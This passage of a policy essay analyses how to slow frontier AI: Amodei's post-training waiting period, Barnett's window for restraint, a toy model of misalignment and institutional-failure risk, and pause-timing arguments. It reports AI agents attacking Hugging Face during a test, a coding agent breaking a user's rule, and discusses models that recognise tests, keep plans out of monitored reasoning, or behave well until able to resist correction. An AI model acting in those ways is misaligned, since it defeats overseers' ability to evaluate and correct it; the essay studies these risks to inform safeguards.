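An institution can take years to set up and still act quickly. A stock exchange may take a long time to decide when to suspend trading, but once it has a rule and software to apply it, it can stop trading within seconds. Likewise, a legislature could spend three years on a law that lets an official halt a training run within an hour, and the delay wouldn't matter as long as the law was in place before the emergency.

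The US government already has some useful powers. It had Claude Fable taken down without a law written for the purpose, and critics complained that it acted too hastily. Congress can also demand documents. Mowshowitz endorses Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic so that lawmakers could read METR's full report of about 100 pages.

An institution's powers stay useful longer than its knowledge. An official who can halt training can halt the tenth generation of models as easily as the first. But an inspector who learned to find misalignment by reading models' written reasoning may be of little help once models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Inspectors therefore still need some time to learn about each generation.

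The burden of proof also affects how fast officials have to be. If models arrive daily and developers can proceed unless a regulator objects, any model officials don't review in time goes ahead. If developers need permission first, a slow review delays them instead. An agency therefore doesn't have to work as fast as AI advances if it can make developers wait for approval and catch those who don't.

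This would be hard to sustain. If an agency kept every model waiting for a year, companies, customers and the armed forces would put enormous pressure on it to approve models it hadn't understood. The agency would also have to be set up first. If Todd's extrapolation is right, AI could be doing nearly all the research at Anthropic before Illinois' required audits begin in 2028.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

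Under the speed limit that Amodei proposed in November, a developer that finished a new frontier model would have to wait a set time before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei thinks even a short delay is enough to keep a new model from starting on its successor at once. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a "qualified agency" could extend, according to Freedom Bunker. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait over time.

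Anthropic's rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. For two weeks, the company's best model can therefore help with safety research but not capability research, which gives safety a small head start. But the exemption also allows a model that people have barely studied to work on alignment, where a misaligned system might do lasting damage.

With a 14-day wait, models could help build their successors at most 26 times a year, compared with 365 in Hammond's scenario. The limit would be six times a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Older models could continue capability research in the meantime, but each new gain would take longer to contribute to the next.

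Whether people could learn enough during the wait is a separate question. Some recent investigations give an idea of how long such work takes.

| Task | Time taken | 14 days enough? | 60 days enough? | 90 days enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood staff | 6 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A team at OpenAI noticing its agents' message board | About 2 weeks | Barely | Yes | Yes |
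| OpenAI finding that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, counted from the first messages | Nearly 10 weeks | No | No | Yes |
| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | 11 weeks | No | No | Yes |
| Apollo's study of four claims about OpenAI's models | 4 months (planned) | No | No | No |

In two weeks, evaluators could repeat the standard tests, read a sample of the model's reasoning and look into a known incident. In 90 days, they could do a serious assessment if they had access from the first day.

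There are some things they couldn't learn in either. If a model is barred from capability research, they can't observe how it behaves when it does that research. Faults that appear only after months of use would stay hidden, and more days of testing won't help much if the model recognizes the tests.

The power to extend the wait may matter more than the wait's initial length. Under a fixed 60-day rule, the model could start work on its successor on day 61 even if evaluators had found something alarming on day 59, unless another law let officials stop it. An agency that could extend the wait until it was satisfied would in effect be applying the safety benchmark with a minimum delay. It would need staff who could make that judgment within 60 days.

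Congress would also have to define what counts as a new model. Otherwise, a developer that kept training the same model a little at a time could claim it never finished one.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can audit the 14-day rule and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work. The blogger, who uses coding agents every day, says one twice broke a rule he had written in capital letters. His broader point is sound, since a written rule does little unless software or an inspector enforces it. Outside evaluators with employee-level access could check some of this if they could see what the new model was doing.

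### If rivals don't wait

Another common criticism is that a company that waits will lose to one that doesn't. Google kept releasing models in the autumn of 2026 while Anthropic held back, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Freedom Bunker quotes a reaction mocking Amodei for asking the government to stop self-improvement just as Google might be achieving it.

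The size of the loss depends on how much better each new model is at research. Suppose a new model would make research 10% faster than its predecessor does. Keeping it off capability research for 90 days then means losing about nine days of progress, because the older model keeps working. But if the new model would make research ten times as fast, the same wait means losing 810 days of progress at the old rate, or more than two years.

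A waiting period would put little burden on developers now, but it would also do little to slow AI. It would slow AI most once models had become very good at building their successors, which is also when a developer would have the strongest reason to cheat. If companies follow a voluntary rule while doing so is easy, that is weak evidence that they would follow it later.

A federal law would bind all American developers equally, but not Chinese ones. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. They could lose nine days per generation and stay ahead, but a two-year delay would put them behind. Amodei would also use export controls on chips to hold China back. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China could push the frontier forward by itself.

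The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that when one lab stops, it becomes easier for others to stop too. This works only if rivals see the same danger, and Google's releases suggest that its leaders either didn't see it or thought they could manage it. Irving also thinks the danger is already great enough that no lab should continue capability research, even if its rivals do. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree in August but had become less sure.

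### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Even governments that agreed on the danger might act too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they should. Barnett works at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded.

Barnett starts from a plan in which states ban training above a certain amount of computing power. They gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Other states verify that they comply. He then looks for developments that would make this plan much harder or impossible to carry out, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

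| What could fail | How it could happen | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Officials can't find existing chips or track new ones, or someone defeats the monitoring | Difficult for lost chips; possible for monitoring |
| Limits on training | Developers find more efficient methods or a new approach to AI, spread training over many small clusters, or evade research restrictions | Almost impossible for better methods; difficult for the rest |
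| Keeping dangerous models from existing | Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases an autonomous one | Almost impossible |
| Political support | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspections or fail to enforce the rules, or geopolitics changes | Difficult for dependence and geopolitics; possible for the rest |

Better methods weaken a training limit because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between three and 60 every year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over six years at the lower rate, or in about 20 months at the higher rate. Inspectors can find a data center with 100,000 chips far more easily than a room with 100.

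Automated AI research would speed up this erosion. It would also defeat one of Barnett's remedies, tracking the fairly small number of people who can advance frontier AI, because inspectors achieve little by interviewing researchers about their work if AI does the research. He therefore counts a model that can substantially help build dangerous successors as catastrophically dangerous, even if it could not do great harm directly.

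Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Controlling use is much harder, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Deleting the model might not reassure a rival state, because no government could easily prove that it had kept no copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

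This complicates Amodei's waiting period, which limits how developers use a model that already exists. Embedded evaluators might be able to check how a cooperative company uses its model, but inspectors would find this far harder in a country that wanted to hide it.

Barnett doubts that anyone would recognize the point of no return. Researchers don't understand AI development well enough to predict which model will be able to automate their work, and a model that does research looks less alarming than one that can design a weapon. People would probably also disagree about the risk of using a model that automates research. Anthropic and METR had a milder disagreement of this kind over the July 15 models, even though METR had seen far more of the evidence than any government inspector is likely to see.

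Barnett gives no probability that the window will close by a particular date, and his plan depends on rival states letting inspectors in. But his advice to prepare early doesn't depend on knowing the date. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, so governments could start tracking it at fairly low cost. If they wait for proof that a dangerous model is close, they may have to search for chips that someone has already hidden.

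## A simple model of the two benchmarks

Governments that keep the power to slow AI down will still have to decide how long to wait and what to wait for. A small model can help by making each side of the dispute state its assumptions. Nobody has measured the real quantities, so all the numbers in the model are invented, and comparisons between cases are more useful than any single figure.

Suppose a developer waits t months before building its next frontier model. The chance that this model is dangerously misaligned is m, which falls as alignment research advances. If the model is misaligned, institutions may still stop or contain it. The chance that they fail is f, which falls as they gain staff, powers and practice.

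m(t) = m0 × exp(−s × t / A)

f(t) = fmin + (f0 − fmin) × exp(−t / G)

risk(t) = m(t) × f(t)

Here m0 is the chance of misalignment with no wait, and s is the share of the time that people use for alignment. A is the number of months of full-time alignment research that would reduce the chance of misalignment by about 63%. Institutions start with a chance f0 of failing, and a larger G means they improve more slowly. Preparation can't reduce that chance below fmin, because some models might cause a strict, permanent loss of control before anyone could respond.

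With m0 = 0.2, A = 12, s = 1, f0 = 0.8, fmin = 0.3 and G = 24, the model gives these results:

| Wait | Chance of misalignment (m) | Chance that institutions fail (f) | Risk (m × f) | Risk if nobody works on alignment (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 16% | 16% |
| 12 months | 7.4% | 60% | 4.4% | 12.1% |
| 24 months | 2.7% | 48% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 36 months | 1.0% | 41% | 0.4% | 8.2% |

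The last column describes a country that spends the whole wait improving its institutions and none of it on alignment. Waiting lowers its risk, but even an endless wait would leave a risk of 6%.

### What people do with the time

Critics of the adaptation benchmark would set f to 1 throughout, because they expect a misaligned model to defeat any institution. The risk then equals m, which is 20% with no wait, 7.4% after one year and 2.7% after two. Waiting still greatly reduces the risk, but only through research.

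Research also reduces the risk more than better institutions do with the original values, dividing it by 7.4 over two years, compared with about 1.7 for institutions. But this depends heavily on A. If alignment research were ten times slower (A = 120), two years would lower m only from 20% to 16.4%. The risk would still fall by half, to 7.9%, mostly because institutions had improved. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would assume both slow research and an f close to 1. Two years would then reduce the risk very little, which fits his preference for halting AI.

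The assumption that people would use the whole wait for alignment is optimistic. During a real slowdown, some researchers would look for cheaper ways to train models, and others would work on products. With a two-year wait, m falls to 13.4% if people use 20% of the time for alignment, and to 4.0% if they use 80%.

These figures don't depend on f, so they apply even in the critics' case, where institutions could never catch a misaligned model. Those institutions would still cut the risk by more than two thirds if they raised s from 0.2 to 0.8. Alignment researchers could then get as far in two years as they would in eight years with s at 0.2.

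This is a good reply to the claim that institutional time adds nothing, but it assumes that institutions can raise s. A company can raise s without any law, as Anthropic did when it moved staff to alignment and security. Companies might meet a legal quota by relabeling product work. The model also treats every hour of alignment work as equally useful, but some of that work might teach AIs to pass tests without lowering m.

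### When one deception defeats both safeguards

Multiplying m by f gives the right answer only if f is the chance that institutions fail against the models that are still misaligned after the wait. Those models won't be typical, because researchers will have fixed the faults they could find, and institutions will probably have trouble finding the rest too.

Suppose that 2 of the original 20 percentage points come from deceptive models that would both pass the researchers' tests and evade the monitors. Neither research nor better institutions reduce that part, so the risk never falls below 2%, however long people wait. After two years, the risk is 3.2% instead of 1.3%, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the deceptive models.

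*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against assuming that safeguards are independent. Several can fail together if they rely on the same information, infrastructure or technical assumptions. OpenAI, for example, uses its models' written reasoning both to judge alignment and to catch misbehavior, so a model that kept its plans out of that reasoning could get past both checks.

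Safeguards that depend on different things would help. A barrier that cuts a model off from the internet works, as long as it holds, no matter what the model writes. But the people who decide when to remove the barrier may rely on the same misleading tests.

### Why keeping pace does not close a gap

The adaptation benchmark is a rule about speed, but safety depends on the level institutions have reached relative to what the models can do. If institutions start far behind the models and both advance at the same speed, institutions will stay far behind.

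Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to evaluate, constrain and interrupt them. If control grows as fast as capability, the gap doesn't widen. But they point out that this isn't enough if the safeguards were inadequate to begin with.

Suppose capability scores 100 on some scale and control scores 60. If each gains 10 points a year, the gap stays at 40. A similar-sounding policy, in which each grows by 10% a year, widens the gap to 44 after one year and about 104 after ten.

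No such scale exists, and Sienicki and Sienicki use the gap only to organize questions. They also note that a widening gap can be harmless for a while if the safeguards started with a large margin. Slow institutions aren't necessarily a problem either, if existing restrictions cover a new model or its developer has to wait.

In the simple model, keeping pace means that m and f stay the same from one generation of AI to the next. If each AI model has a 16% chance of escaping control and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the next five escapes is 58%. If developers first waited until the risk per model was 1.3% and then kept pace, the chance would be about 6%.

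A society with inadequate safeguards therefore has to catch up before it can safely keep pace. Until it does, AI would have to advance more slowly than institutions improve, or stop. In theory, the safety benchmark avoids this problem because it does not set a speed.

### Three rules for going ahead

A government could make developers wait for alignment, for institutions, or for both. In this illustration, alignment is good enough when m is at most 2%, and institutions are good enough when f is at most 50%. The table shows how long each wait lasts and the risk when it ends.

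| Rule | 20% of the time used for alignment | 80% used for alignment | 80% used, with research twice as fast (A = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for alignment | 138 months, 0.6% risk | 35 months, 0.8% risk | 17 months, 1.1% risk |
| Wait for institutions | 22 months, 6.9% risk | 22 months, 2.3% risk | 22 months, 0.5% risk |
| Wait for both | 138 months, 0.6% risk | 35 months, 0.8% risk | 22 months, 0.5% risk |

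A government that waits only for institutions to adapt gives the go-ahead after 22 months in all three cases, although the risk is about 13 times as high in the worst case as in the best. Its indicators would be the same in all three. Waiting for alignment keeps the risk at about 1% or less, but this could take more than eleven years.

Waiting both for society to adapt and for alignment research to finish takes as long as the slower of the two. This is longer than waiting for alignment alone only if alignment research finishes first, which might happen if AI came to do most of that research.

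The table assumes that someone can tell when m has reached 2%, and at present nobody can. Requiring developers to wait for institutions as well is useful mainly because people may be wrong about m. Suppose developers use 80% of the time for alignment and wrongly announce after six months that they have succeeded. The true m is 13.4%, and the risk of going ahead is 9.2%. If they also had to wait for institutions, they would wait another 16 months, and continued alignment work during that time would lower the risk to 2.3%.

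The best-known demand with two conditions is a short statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan also had "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. A poll released with the statement found that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

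The demand for scientific consensus is a strict safety benchmark, but public buy-in is different from institutional capacity. Voters could be enthusiastic about superintelligence in a country whose regulator has no staff, and f would be as high as before. A good reason to require public support is that it gives people a say in a decision that affects all of them. It makes them safer only if they use that say to demand things like a competent regulator.

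The statement also covers only superintelligence, so developers could build a series of models just below that level without meeting either condition. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement lacked details on how to carry out a moratorium. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Those details include who decides when scientists agree. If a few prominent dissenters were enough to prevent a consensus, the ban might never end.

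### What waiting costs

In the model so far, a longer wait is always safer. Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks some forms of it could do more harm than good.

Carlsmith is most worried about concentrated power. A national regulator can stop and start companies' projects without building AI itself, but no such neutral body exists between countries. Rival states might merge their work into a single project, or one state might use military superiority to impose restraint on the others. Either way, a few people could end up controlling the world's most powerful AI. He also thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was secretly improving AI algorithms would be frightening in itself.

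Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian rivals, either because only the democracies regulate or because a pause gives rivals time to catch up. Waiting for evidence of alignment adds another risk, because an international body that checked an American safety case might have to read a company's most valuable secrets, and some of the body's staff might pass them to China. A complete ban avoids this risk because nobody has to judge a safety case, but it provides no way to approve a safe model.

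Secret projects limit how long any pause can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer stopped and everyone else kept improving at that rate, a project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half years. He expects progress to slow during a pause, and thinks a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years. So a 35-month wait may be possible, but a 138-month wait looks very hard to enforce.

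A slowdown also creates overhang, a buildup of unused potential for progress. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a pause during which chips and algorithms continue to improve. When it ends, developers can use all the improvements at once, and AI may advance explosively. A pause meant to help society adapt could then leave it with more to adapt to, since people will have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

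A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose overhang by itself would double m, the chance of misalignment, every 30 months, because the next AI model would be a bigger leap. If people use 80% of a two-year wait for alignment, m still falls from 20% to 7%. If they use 20% of it, m rises to 23%, and the total risk falls from 16% to about 11% only because institutions have improved.

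Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some apply much less to a company that slows down on its own.

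### How long a wait is worth it

Carlsmith also considers an idealized pause that works perfectly and has no side effects. Even during such a pause, people would die whom safe superintelligence might have saved. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for at least a few years.

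Applying this test to the simple model means treating the next AI model as the superintelligence. With the original values, waiting lowers the risk by 11.6 percentage points in the first year, 3.1 in the second, 0.9 in the third and 0.3 in the fourth. Someone who compared these gains only with the 0.75% of people who die each year would stop waiting after three years. Someone who compared them only with the 0.1% chance of another existential catastrophe would stop after four.

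If people used only 20% of the time for alignment, the gain would stay above 0.75 points for five years, and the risk at the end would be 2.5% instead of 0.4%. They would have reason to wait longer and would still end up less safe.

Bostrom works through a similar trade-off in more detail, counting only the interests of people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once is better than never launching unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, more than the 40 without it.

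Launching later can be better still. In Bostrom's basic model, the chance of catastrophe falls exponentially with time, just as m does. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (h0 + r) / (h0 − h1)]

Here p0 is the initial chance of catastrophe and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is h0 (1/40) before a successful launch and h1 (1/1,400) after it. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately.

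The simple model's values can be used in the formula if every misaligned launch is fatal (f = 1). If all of the time goes to alignment (r = 1), the best wait is about 26 months, with a 2.4% chance of catastrophe at launch. If only 20% of the time goes to alignment (r = 0.2), the best wait is about 37 months, with a 10.8% chance. On Bostrom's assumptions, if safety work is slow, people should accept about a one-in-nine chance that everyone dies, because so many of them would die of other causes while they waited.

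Carlsmith calls it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people in a decision like this. Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. Including them would probably justify longer waits, since extinction would also prevent all later lives, but it might not rule out taking some risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers what would be rational for humanity as a whole, and finds that a risk of a few percent could surprisingly easily be worth taking.

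In a more realistic version of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once developers can study the actual system, then slows as they run out of easy improvements. His advice is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause, often for months or a few years, before deploying it. This resembles Amodei's argument that researchers learn most from the most capable models. But Bostrom counts only the danger of deploying the system, so he assumes it does no harm while people study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, in the period when he would have developers pause. His advice is sound only if developers can hold the system securely.

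Bostrom also examines the case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is and developers can only test it. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, with no fixed launch date. This is close to the safety benchmark. In his simulation, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so the results are noisy but unbiased. A model that recognized the tests would pass more often than its actual risk warrants, and developers following the same policy would launch it too early.

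### What slow adoption can teach

Economists have studied the related question of how quickly to adopt a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), each sector of an economy can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

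Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so it is best to adopt the technology in a few sectors at first and in more of them as confidence grows. In one example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop, and the yearly damage in a sector would be one to five times its output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8.

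A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, but only if a disaster would do a lot of damage. Faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging, and when future gains are very large, a short delay matters little by comparison. If the damage would be small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. Governments could correct this with taxes, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. In a competing model by the economist Joshua Gans, making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance, though a lawsuit would come too late if the harm were irreversible.

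This is probably the best economic argument for something like the adaptation benchmark, because it gives a reason to go slowly besides sparing people disruption. However, it concerns how widely people use a technology, so it leaves out harm that begins inside the company training an AI system. In the model, people also learn at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more or increase the danger. They add that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best, so better institutions could shorten the wait.

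The larger difficulty is that a quiet period may not be evidence of safety. In their example, 20 years without a disaster lower the chance of a future disaster from 20% to about 8%. That is reasonable for a technology whose faults appear at random. But a misaligned model that behaved well until it had enough power to resist correction would produce the same quiet years as a safe one. People who took those years as evidence of safety would give it more to do.
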